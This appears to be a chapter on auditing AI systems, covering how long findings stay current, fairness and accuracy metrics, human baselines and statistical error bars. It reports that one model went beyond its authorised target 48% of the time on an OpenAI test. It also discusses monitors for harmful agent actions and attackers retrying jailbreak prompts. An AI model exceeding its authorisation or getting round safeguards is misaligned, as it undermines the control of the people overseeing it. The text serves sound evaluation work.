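The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. Models from all five developers favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs, but the bias took a different form in newer models. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. In its successor, the gap in funding rates rose to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000. An auditor who relied on the old report would look for the bias mainly in the amounts and miss most of it.

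### How long does a finding stay current?

Suppose a company changes its system materially every eight weeks. An auditor freezes a copy of the new version on the day of a change, examines it for six weeks and publishes the result at once. The finding is then current for two weeks, until the next change.

This best case assumes that the auditor starts as soon as the system changes. If the auditor starts a week late, the finding is current for only one week, and if the auditor starts two weeks late, it is out of date on the day of publication. Even if the auditor started again after every change, the public would have a current finding for only two weeks in every eight, or 25% of the time. With one audit a year, the public would have one for two weeks in 52, or about 4% of the time.

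Release dates in Facchini show that an eight-week cycle is realistic. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. On 8 October, eight weeks after the first release, it began sending requests for the older model to the newer one. The old name still worked, so a customer who did not read Google's list of changes might not have noticed. A six-week audit of the older model that began on its release date would have ended on 24 September, three weeks after the newer one came out.

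Anthropic moved at a similar pace. It returned its Fable 5 model to service with a new safety filter on 1 July and released Fable 5.1 about nine weeks later, on 1 September.

Other models stay available much longer. Mistral's large model from December 2025 was still available in October 2026, and OpenAI plans to keep the dated version of GPT-4.1 available until January 2027, 21 months after its release. A customer who can stay with a dated version can therefore use an audit's findings for longer, although the GPT-4.1 results show that even a dated version may not behave the same for a year.

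Faster audits would help, but they examine less. A five-day test of Gemini 3.7 Flash could have stayed current for 51 of the model's 56 days, though it would have been as shallow as the pre-release tests that evaluators complain about. Findings about a company tend to last longer than findings about a model. If an auditor establishes that nobody at a company has the authority to stop a dangerous test, that stays true as new versions come out, until the company changes its rules.

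### Expiry dates and triggers for a new audit

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of an audit to how fast its subject changes.

| What the auditor examines | Examples | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving parts of the company | Governance, safety culture, security | Once or twice a year |
| Events and decisions | Training runs, releases, incidents | After each one |
| Fast-changing behaviour | The live system's answers, its settings, users' habits | Continuously, with automated monitoring |

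Each finding would also come with validity conditions, which are facts that must stay true for it to hold. A finding about a customer service chatbot might hold only while the company uses the same model version and safety filter, and only while the chatbot cannot issue refunds. If a condition failed, the finding would automatically expire or drop to a lower level of assurance until an auditor reviewed the change. Findings could also have a fixed end date.

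Other industries already do something similar. In aviation, for example, an organisation must apply for an amended certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But Brundage and colleagues note that AI systems may change far more often than products in other regulated industries, and that their behaviour may shift gradually.

METR (2026) attached a limited condition of this kind to its May review of an Anthropic risk report, promising another update if the final public version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. The condition was easy to apply because METR could compare two texts. A condition about a model's behaviour is harder to check, especially for people who did not build the model.

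Automatic expiry also depends on the auditor finding out about changes. Facchini examined the documents of the five developers and of Together AI, a company that hosts DeepSeek's models. None of their contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same. The notice they promise before withdrawing a generally available model ranges from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months but gave three for the models in the study.

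Facchini recommends that every answer from a model be labeled with the version that produced it, and that developers be required to announce changes to their models. Auditors could also test a whole class of models at once, since the direction of a bias may persist when one model replaces another. But an employer who has to report a particular impact ratio would need a new test, because the size of the bias may change.

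The biggest undecided question is which changes should trigger a new audit. An older proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, lists three candidates:

- a model does better than all earlier models on general tests of ability;
- the developer changes the system significantly, for example by adding web search or letting customers train the model further;
- someone else's invention makes the model more capable, such as new software that lets it carry out longer tasks.

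The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessments especially valuable when a model approaches or reaches a dangerous level of ability, or when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard. The Forum does not say how large a change has to be to warrant an assessment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which errors matter.

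Some changes are hard to classify. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 did not change the model's weights, but it could have changed which requests the system refused. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's answers. Requiring a full audit after every such change would take up nearly all the time of the few qualified auditors, but requiring one only for new models would have left GPT-4.1 without another audit for a year while its pattern of bias changed.

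A practical compromise would be to repeat a small set of tests after every change and start a full audit only if the results moved by more than a set threshold. The auditor should set this threshold in advance, because a developer could choose one that its updates would never exceed. The threshold would also have to allow for chance, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

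## Which performance measures should be used, and what counts as good enough?

Anyone setting a threshold, either for passing an audit or for triggering a new one, first has to choose what to measure. That choice can change whether a system passes. For example, a medical tool could be right about 90% of patients even though five out of six of its alarms are false, and an auditor could truthfully report either figure.

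### The basic measures

Suppose a tool reads patients' records and flags those who may have a disease. The auditor compares each result with the ground truth and sorts the patients into four groups:

- true positives (TP), who have the disease and whom the tool flagged;
- false positives (FP), who are healthy but whom the tool flagged;
- true negatives (TN), who are healthy and whom the tool cleared;
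- false negatives (FN), who have the disease but whom the tool cleared.

Most of the common metrics are ratios of these counts.

| Metric | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all patients | How often is the tool right? |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of sick people does it flag? |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | What share of healthy people does it clear? |
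| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of flagged people are sick? |
| Calibration | Among people with a predicted risk of r, the share who are sick should be r | Does a "30% risk" mean 30%? |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate | Does the tool select some groups less often? |

The false positive rate is 1 minus specificity, and the false negative rate is 1 minus sensitivity.

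Most tools produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which the tool flags a patient. A lower cut-off catches more sick people but also flags more healthy ones, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. An auditor who reports only one of the two measures shows only one side of this trade-off.

A tool can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 2% of patients have a disease, a tool that gives every patient a 2% risk is perfectly calibrated, but doctors could not use it to decide whom to examine.

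### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose the tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital uses it on 10,000 people. The probability that a positive result is correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of people who have the disease.

| | Half have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 5,000 | 200 |
| Sick people flagged | 4,500 | 180 |
| Healthy people flagged | 500 | 980 |
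| Precision | 4,500 / 5,000 = 90% | 180 / 1,160 = about 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The tool is the same in both columns. When the disease is rare, there are so many healthy people that even a 10% error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are sick people. A tool that labelled everyone healthy would be 98% accurate in the second column, more accurate than the real tool, but it would miss every sick person.

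The same arithmetic applies to software that monitors AI agents for harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and specificity raises about 111 false alarms for every harmful action it catches. An auditor who tests the monitor on a set in which half the actions are harmful will measure a precision of 90%, but its precision in use will be about 0.9%. Auditors should therefore report sensitivity and specificity together, and calculate precision for the base rate of harmful actions where the monitor will be used.

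### The impact ratio and the four-fifths guideline

Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of the 200 men who apply and 11 of the 50 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73. This is below the 0.8 threshold in the US four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb under which enforcement agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 can still argue that the procedure is necessary for the job, and a ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee that the procedure is legal.

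If the tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, so an auditor should give little weight to a narrow pass or fail with groups this small. The employer could also have reached 0.80 by rejecting five more men, which would not have helped any women.

The ratio also leaves out much of what an applicant or employer would want to know:

- It takes no account of ability, so drawing names from a hat would give a ratio close to 1.
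- It covers only people who applied. If the job advertisement reached few women, the ratio can look fine.
- It can hide large differences in rejections. A tool that selects 99% of men and 95% of women has a ratio of 0.96, but it rejects women five times as often.
- A tool can pass for women and for Black applicants while failing for Black women, unless the auditor checks the combined groups.

Auditors often compare groups in this way because they have no ground truth. Others check whether a system gives the same output when they repeat the input. Harvey and colleagues point out that neither check can show whether a system measures what it is supposed to. A tool that rates honesty from handwriting could treat all groups alike and give the same sample the same rating every time without measuring honesty.

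### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica relied on error rates when it reported that COMPAS was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

A hypothetical score rates 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, as having a "high" or "low" risk of reoffending. In both groups, 60% of people rated "high" reoffend, as do 20% of those rated "low", so the score means the same thing in both groups. However, half of group A reoffends, compared with only 30% of group B.

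| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Score high and reoffend | 450 | 150 |
| Score high and do not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 300 / 500 = 60% | 100 / 700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 50 / 500 = 10% | 150 / 300 = 50% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely to get a high score as those in group B. The gap comes from different base rates of reoffending, even though nobody designed the score to treat the groups differently.

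The general result takes only a few steps. Let p be the base rate in a group of N people.

1. The number of true positives is sensitivity × p × N.
2. By the definition of precision, the number of false positives is the number of true positives × (1 − precision) / precision.
3. The number of people who do not reoffend is (1 − p) × N.
4. Dividing the false positives by that number gives: false positive rate = sensitivity × p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision.

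If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates. The practical exception is a score that produces no false alarms, because its precision is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. A score with many levels can sometimes produce equal error rates at one cut-off, but a "high" score then corresponds to a different risk in each group.

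An auditor therefore has to choose between the two measures, or report both and let someone else choose. Equal error rates matter most to a defendant who would not have reoffended but is jailed because of a high score. A judge who acts on the score needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. A vendor should not be allowed to make the choice by publishing only the measure on which its product looks fair.

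The base rates may also be wrong, because courts can count arrests but not all crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, a score that predicts arrests accurately will overstate that group's risk of offending.

Even an accurate audit of a tool's scores may not show what happens to people. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which judges rarely used a tool that predicts reoffending, so an audit of its scores would reveal little about their decisions. They also cite a case in which audits overstated the racial bias of a child welfare tool because caseworkers reduced some of it by following the tool selectively.

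### One try or many?

General-purpose models answer open questions, so auditors have even more freedom in defining success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers scored the answers in several ways.

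| What counts as success | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| A correct answer on one try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one correct answer in four tries, for every question in a family | 100% |
| A correct answer on all four tries, for every question in a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

The models would appear to have mastered these tasks if we looked only at the middle row. Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

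The strictest measure requires 16 correct answers per family. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would meet this standard for only about 61% of families (0.97^16). The best models did much better, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions, and an auditor can warn users about those tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

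Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these percentages do not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Comparing the measures is still informative because all of them use the same questions.

The right measure depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone will notice it. A programmer who can automatically test each attempt may only need a model to succeed once in four tries, but a company that lets a model send payments needs it to be right every time.

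### What is the denominator?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It would be natural to conclude that 59% of the model's answers were false. But the testing company's page on the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as:

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

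The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly.

Results for two earlier models show how much the definition matters. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the accuracy, rate and net score below, and the other two rows are calculated from them.

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
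|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 63 |
| Incorrect | about 8 | about 19 |
| Partial or not attempted | about 42 | about 18 |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 51% |
| Net score | 42 | 43 |

GPT-6 Astra scores 13 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon on accuracy, but Argon has a much lower hallucination rate. Their net scores, which subtract incorrect answers from correct ones, are almost equal. A company that wants as many right answers as possible would choose Astra, while one whose staff cannot check the answers might prefer Argon.

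Journalists can easily get the denominator wrong. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* described the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to more than 100%. Under the correct definition, the model got about 40% of all questions wrong.

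The rate can also rise while a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its rate is 25 / 50 = 50%. If the next version gets 80 right and 15 wrong and declines 5, its rate is 15 / 20 = 75%, even though it makes fewer mistakes. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, as *Why language models hallucinate* notes, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model performs well.

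Accuracy alone has the opposite fault. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, a model gains points on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, as in the net score, and 90% with a penalty of 9, which would better suit a tool that advises on drug doses.

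Combining measures into one index still requires deciding how much each should count. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. For a medical product, it could be reasonable to give avoiding hallucination more weight than accuracy.

### Does the test measure the right thing?

A precise score is of little use if the test measures the wrong property. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

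Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They searched more than 46,000 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts examined the ones that qualified. They found weaknesses in nearly every paper:

- About 78% of the papers defined the property they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example.
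- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.
- About 32% compared models with a human baseline, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who examined the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, including some that are widely used.

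Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example. This test is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of primary-school arithmetic word problems, and a model's final answer must match the correct one exactly. A model whose reasoning is sound can still fail a problem because it misreads the story or makes an arithmetic slip. A model can also succeed because it saw the problem in training. When other researchers wrote similar new problems, models scored significantly lower on them, which suggests that some models had seen the original problems in training.

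They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of primary-school maths problems, but that its link to "logical reasoning" needs more support. An auditor can check any benchmark the same way by writing down the claim, the task and the scoring rule, then asking how a system could pass without having the claimed property or fail despite having it.

A higher score is not always better. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests models that stand in for people in surveys. When researchers reworded a question, people gave a consistent answer about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time. That consistency would be excellent in a customer service tool, but it makes a model a poor simulation of the public.

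### Five yardsticks for "good enough"

Once the auditor has a valid measure, someone has to decide which results are acceptable. Five reference standards are common, and the same system can meet one but not another.

| Yardstick | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's claim | "Our tool finds 95% of tumours" | The developer can make an easy claim |
| A legal threshold | An impact ratio of 0.8 | It may be crude, or not exist |
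| Human performance | The tool misses fewer tumours than radiologists do | The result depends on which people, and under what conditions |
| An earlier or rival system | The new model causes half as many accidents | Both systems may be dangerous |
| An absolute limit on risk | No more than one serious failure in a million uses | Very low rates are hard to measure |

An auditor should at least check a developer's claims, because customers rely on them, but that cannot be the only test. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge developers against regulations, industry best practice and the developers' own safety policies. They argue that auditors should be free to define the metrics and criteria, since a company that chooses the measure can choose one on which it does well.

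Legal thresholds are useful because everyone knows them in advance. But most uses of AI have no legal threshold. Even New York's hiring law, which requires employers to publish impact ratios, sets no minimum.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is easy and often informative. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. That is a large improvement on this test, but it doesn't establish that Astra will stay within its limits in other situations. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether both models ran without those safeguards.

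The comparison is also invalid if the test changes. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 15% in September. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Argon's rate at 4% on a revised set of questions. A new model's October rate was therefore not comparable with Argon's September rate. Some safety benchmarks, such as AILuminate, avoid this problem by grading every system against fixed reference systems.

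Relative standards are least suitable for severe or very frequent harms. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and an update cuts the share with a harmful answer from 0.1% to 0.01%. That is a tenfold improvement, but the chatbot still gives harmful answers in 1,000 conversations a day. Setting an absolute limit would require someone to decide whether 1,000 is acceptable. For the worst outcomes, such as a model helping to cause a catastrophe, auditors have no safe predecessor to compare with and cannot observe the rate, so they have to judge an argument about the risk instead of a measured figure.

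### What makes a human baseline fair?

Whether a model is "better than humans" depends on which humans it is compared with. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, experts with doctorates score 65%, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with access to the web. A model that scored 50% would do better than the people from other fields but worse than the experts.

The conditions matter as much as the people. *VISTA* (2026) compares models with human players on three sets of computer games, and each set has a different kind of baseline:

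- For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers tested 486 members of the public, with ten first-time players per game. They kept a game only if at least two players finished it. The baseline for each level counts only the people who completed that level, so it describes successful players, not typical ones.
- For GameWorld, two computer science graduate students each attempted 170 tasks. One had studied the rules and practised the controls, and the other had never seen the games. *VISTA* uses the beginner's results.
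- For AI GameStore, 106 people recruited online had two minutes per game.

A claim of "human-level" play would mean something different under each of these baselines, though none of them is wrong. Two students, for example, are too few to represent people in general.

A small sample of people can be misleading when scores are close. SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. With so few people, the 1.8-point gap is not strong evidence that people outperform every tested model, a statement the team has since crossed out.

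People can also score below 100%. In *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, five people each answered 300 questions and agreed with the official answers about 85% of the time, with individual scores between 84% and 87%. When careful people disagree with the official answers this often, some questions may be ambiguous or some of the answers wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible, so a system would have to give wrong answers to get a perfect score.

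The choice of tasks can also favour people or models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) recommends that researchers ignore model performance when establishing that people can solve a task. If they look for questions that models get wrong and people get right, people will outscore models.

The fairest comparison for an AI system is usually with the people who would otherwise do the job. They should have the information, tools and time they have at work, and a reason to try hard. The auditor should score them by the same rules as the system, count their failures and report how much their results vary. A hospital considering a tool for reading scans should compare it with its own radiologists on an ordinary day, not with students or the best specialist in the country.

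If radiologists will use the tool rather than be replaced by it, the auditor should also compare radiologists who have the tool with radiologists who don't. A tool that outperforms radiologists on its own could still make their work worse if they trust it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right.

### Who should set the threshold?

An auditor can calculate that a lower cut-off would find 20 more cancers and send 900 more healthy people for a biopsy. Calculation can't settle whether that is worthwhile, because the answer depends on how people weigh missed cancers against unnecessary biopsies, and auditors have no special authority on that.

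For harms that fall on the public, a legislature or regulator should set the limit after hearing from the people who would suffer the errors, including patients whose cancer the tool would miss and those who would have an unnecessary biopsy. For an ordinary purchase, such as software that sorts invoices, the customer can decide. Developers should supply evidence about what is achievable, but they have an interest in a threshold they already meet. The White House accord is weak for this reason, since it lets the six companies write their own minimum standards.

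Regulators may lack the technical knowledge to choose a good metric, and a threshold written into law can remain long after systems have improved. A sensible division is for regulators to decide how much harm is tolerable and for independent auditors to decide how to measure it, with both decisions reviewed regularly.

Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer whose tool finds 87% of tumours could set the threshold at 85% to make sure it passes. If the auditor later finds a good reason to change the metric or the threshold, the report should give the result under both the old rule and the new one.

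## How much testing does a reliable estimate need?

An auditor tests only some of the cases a system will handle. Even with the right metric and a threshold fixed in advance, a different set of cases would have given a somewhat different result. Statisticians call this sampling error.

The hiring tool that selected 60 of 200 men and 11 of 50 women had an impact ratio of 0.73, which is exact for those 250 people. For next year's applicants, that ratio is only an estimate, and an employer who uses it to predict how the tool will treat them needs to know how far off it could be.

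The usual way to express an estimate's uncertainty is a confidence interval, a range calculated so that a stated share of such ranges, typically 95%, would contain the true value across repeated samples. If 100 auditors each drew a new sample of similar applicants and calculated a 95% interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the tool's true ratio.

### The interval around an impact ratio

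A ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its sampling errors are lopsided. Taking logarithms makes them roughly symmetrical, so auditors can calculate the interval on that scale and convert it back:

1. The natural logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.22 / 0.30) = −0.310.
2. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(1/11 − 1/50 + 1/60 − 1/200) = 0.287.
3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.873 to 0.253.
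4. Converted back, the interval runs from e^−0.873 = 0.42 to e^0.253 = 1.29.

The results are therefore consistent with both a tool that selects women less than half as often as men and one that favours women. The auditor should report the finding as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 0.61 and 0.88. It now excludes 1, so the auditor has good evidence that the tool selects women less often. But it still includes 0.8, so the auditor cannot tell whether the true ratio meets the four-fifths guideline. If the measured ratio stayed at 0.73, the auditor would need about 42 times the original sample, or 8,400 men and 2,100 women, to bring the upper end of the interval below 0.8.

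Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Even with an unlimited number of men, 50 women would give an interval of 0.44 to 1.24. An employer that receives few applications from women could combine several years of records, or a vendor could combine records from several employers. However, if the employers used different cut-offs, the combined ratio might not describe any of them.

Auditors often compare many groups, which raises the risk of a false alarm. If a tool treats everyone alike and an auditor makes ten separate comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The auditor should decide in advance which comparisons matter most, or require stronger evidence for each.

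### Error bars on small test sets

For a single rate p measured on n cases, the textbook 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas of this kind for testing language models. These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised tests are too small for confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). They simulated 80,000 sets of test results, with 3 to 100 questions each, for imaginary models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often.

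Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the textbook formula with either the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about which accuracies are plausible and updates it with the results. Both worked well on small tests and are no worse on large ones, so an auditor has little reason to keep the textbook formula. Its shortfall at 100 questions is modest, though, and reporting no interval is a worse mistake.

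Readers also need to know what an error bar represents. A bar of one standard error on each side covers the true value only about 68% of the time and is about half as long as a 95% interval. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* says that most published error bars have no clear label. Scale AI's leaderboard, for example, labels its bars only as a "range".

### What a clean test can rule out

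Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot 300 times and finds no harmful answer. The textbook formula gives a confidence interval of 0% to 0% for the rate of harmful answers, as if the auditor had proved that the chatbot never gives one.

A better upper limit is the failure rate at which seeing no failures would become surprising. If the chatbot fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper limit. For 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%.

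If an auditor runs n trials and finds no harmful answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. With 10 million conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 harmful answers a day. To rule out rates above one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million trials without a harmful answer. A single harmful answer raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

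This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, an assumption that fails when people search for weaknesses. Suppose each new attempt to get around a chatbot's safeguards has a 0.5% chance of success. An auditor who made 300 attempts would have a 22% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who made 1,000 would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then repeat the successful prompt or publish it. The safeguards might fail close to 100% of the time against people who copied it.

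An auditor who is worried about attackers should report who tried to break the system, for how long, with what access, and the most harmful result they obtained. These details are more useful than an estimate of the share of attacks that will fail, which the auditor should not infer from a test in which no attack succeeded.

### Why 1,000 prompts can count as 182

Auditors often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller number of prompts. If a model fails one version of a prompt, it will probably fail similar versions too, so each rewording adds less information than a new prompt would.

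Suppose an auditor writes 100 templates and makes ten variants of each. The correlation between results within a template is 0.5, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are always the same. The effective number of prompts is:

1,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 1,000 / 5.5 = about 182

The correct interval is √5.5, or about 2.3, times as wide as one that treats all 1,000 prompts as independent. Adding variants would barely narrow it. With 100 variants per template, the auditor would have 10,000 prompts but an effective number of only 198, and adding still more variants could not raise it above 200. Doubling the number of templates instead would double the effective number to 364.

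Real tests can have even stronger clustering. Reading tests, for example, often ask several questions about the same passage. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* reports that accounting for such clusters can make the standard error on popular tests more than three times as large. If the standard error were three times as large, 1,000 questions would provide about as much information as 111 independent ones.

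The usual correction for clustering estimates the correlation from the results, so it also needs enough data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were still too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every test size.

### Correcting an automatic grader

People cannot read tens of thousands of chatbot answers, so auditors often have another language model grade them. The grader makes mistakes, and grading more answers does not remove them.

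Suppose a grader marks 6% of a chatbot's answers as harmful. It catches 90% of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 96% of harmless ones (its specificity). The observed rate is a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.06 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.86 = about 2.3%

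Out of 10,000 answers, the grader flags 600 as harmful, but about 391 of those are harmless. Most of the flags are wrong because harmful answers are rare, just as most positive tests for a rare disease are false.

The correction is very sensitive to the grader's specificity. If that were 95% instead of 96%, the true rate would be 1.2%, and at 94% it would be zero. To measure a specificity of about 96% to within one percentage point, an auditor needs roughly 1,500 harmless answers labeled by people. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide a confidence interval that accounts for the limited numbers of both human labels and graded answers. They suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten harmful and ten harmless answers, to learn which kind needs more labels.

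Measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for every chatbot saves work, but it can reverse a comparison between chatbots, as Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He measured a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, shared error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

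Fiedler recommends that evaluators check the grader separately on each model they compare. This takes more work, but an auditor who skips it may mistake a change in the grader's accuracy for a change in the chatbot's safety.

### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones without estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity. It measures how much the grader overcounts on a random sample that people have also labelled, and subtracts that from the grader's result on the rest:

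estimate = grader's rate on the large set − (grader's rate − human rate) on the small set

Suppose the grader marks 6% of 10,000 answers as harmful. People and the grader then label the same separate random sample of 500 answers. People find 12 harmful answers (2.4%). The grader marks 30 (6%), including 11 of those 12 and 19 harmless ones. The grader overcounts by 3.6 percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 6.0% − 3.6% = 2.4%. The table compares approximate intervals for several methods on these data.

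| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 6.0% | 5.5% to 6.5% |
| Human labels alone | 2.4% | 1.1% to 3.7% |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 2.4% | 0.4% to 4.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.4% | 0.6% to 4.2% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.4% | 1.3% to 3.5% |

Using the grader alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centered on the wrong value. Basic prediction-powered inference does worse here than ignoring the grader, because harmful answers are so rare that the grader's mistakes outnumber them and the method adds more noise than information.

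*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting how much weight the grader gets. In the example, the best weight is about 0.35, where 0 ignores the grader and 1 is the basic method. The gain over human labels alone is small, because a grader with many false alarms provides little information about a rare failure.

The method helps more when the outcome is common. If half of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and the machine grader's labels differ from human labels on 5% of answers, with errors equally common in both directions, 500 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Adding 10,000 machine labels reduces it to about 2.2 points.

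Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the correction for sensitivity and specificity, assuming the human-labelled answers are a random sample of all the answers. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled answers come from somewhere else, while their correction still works as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results give reason to doubt that those rates will stay the same. An auditor who can choose should therefore have people label a random sample of the answers under audit and use the tuned method.

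### Looking at the data more than once

An auditor may want to test a tool every month and raise the alarm as soon as a test finds a difference between groups. If each test uses new data and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fair tool has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Testing only once, at the end of the year, would avoid this, but an unfair tool could reject people unfairly all year.

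Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that lets the auditor look after every applicant. A simplified version works like this:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the tool favours men.
2. For each pair of one man and one woman, she stakes part of her money, say 20%, before seeing the results. If the tool selects only the man, she gains the stake. If it selects only the woman, she loses it. Otherwise nothing changes.
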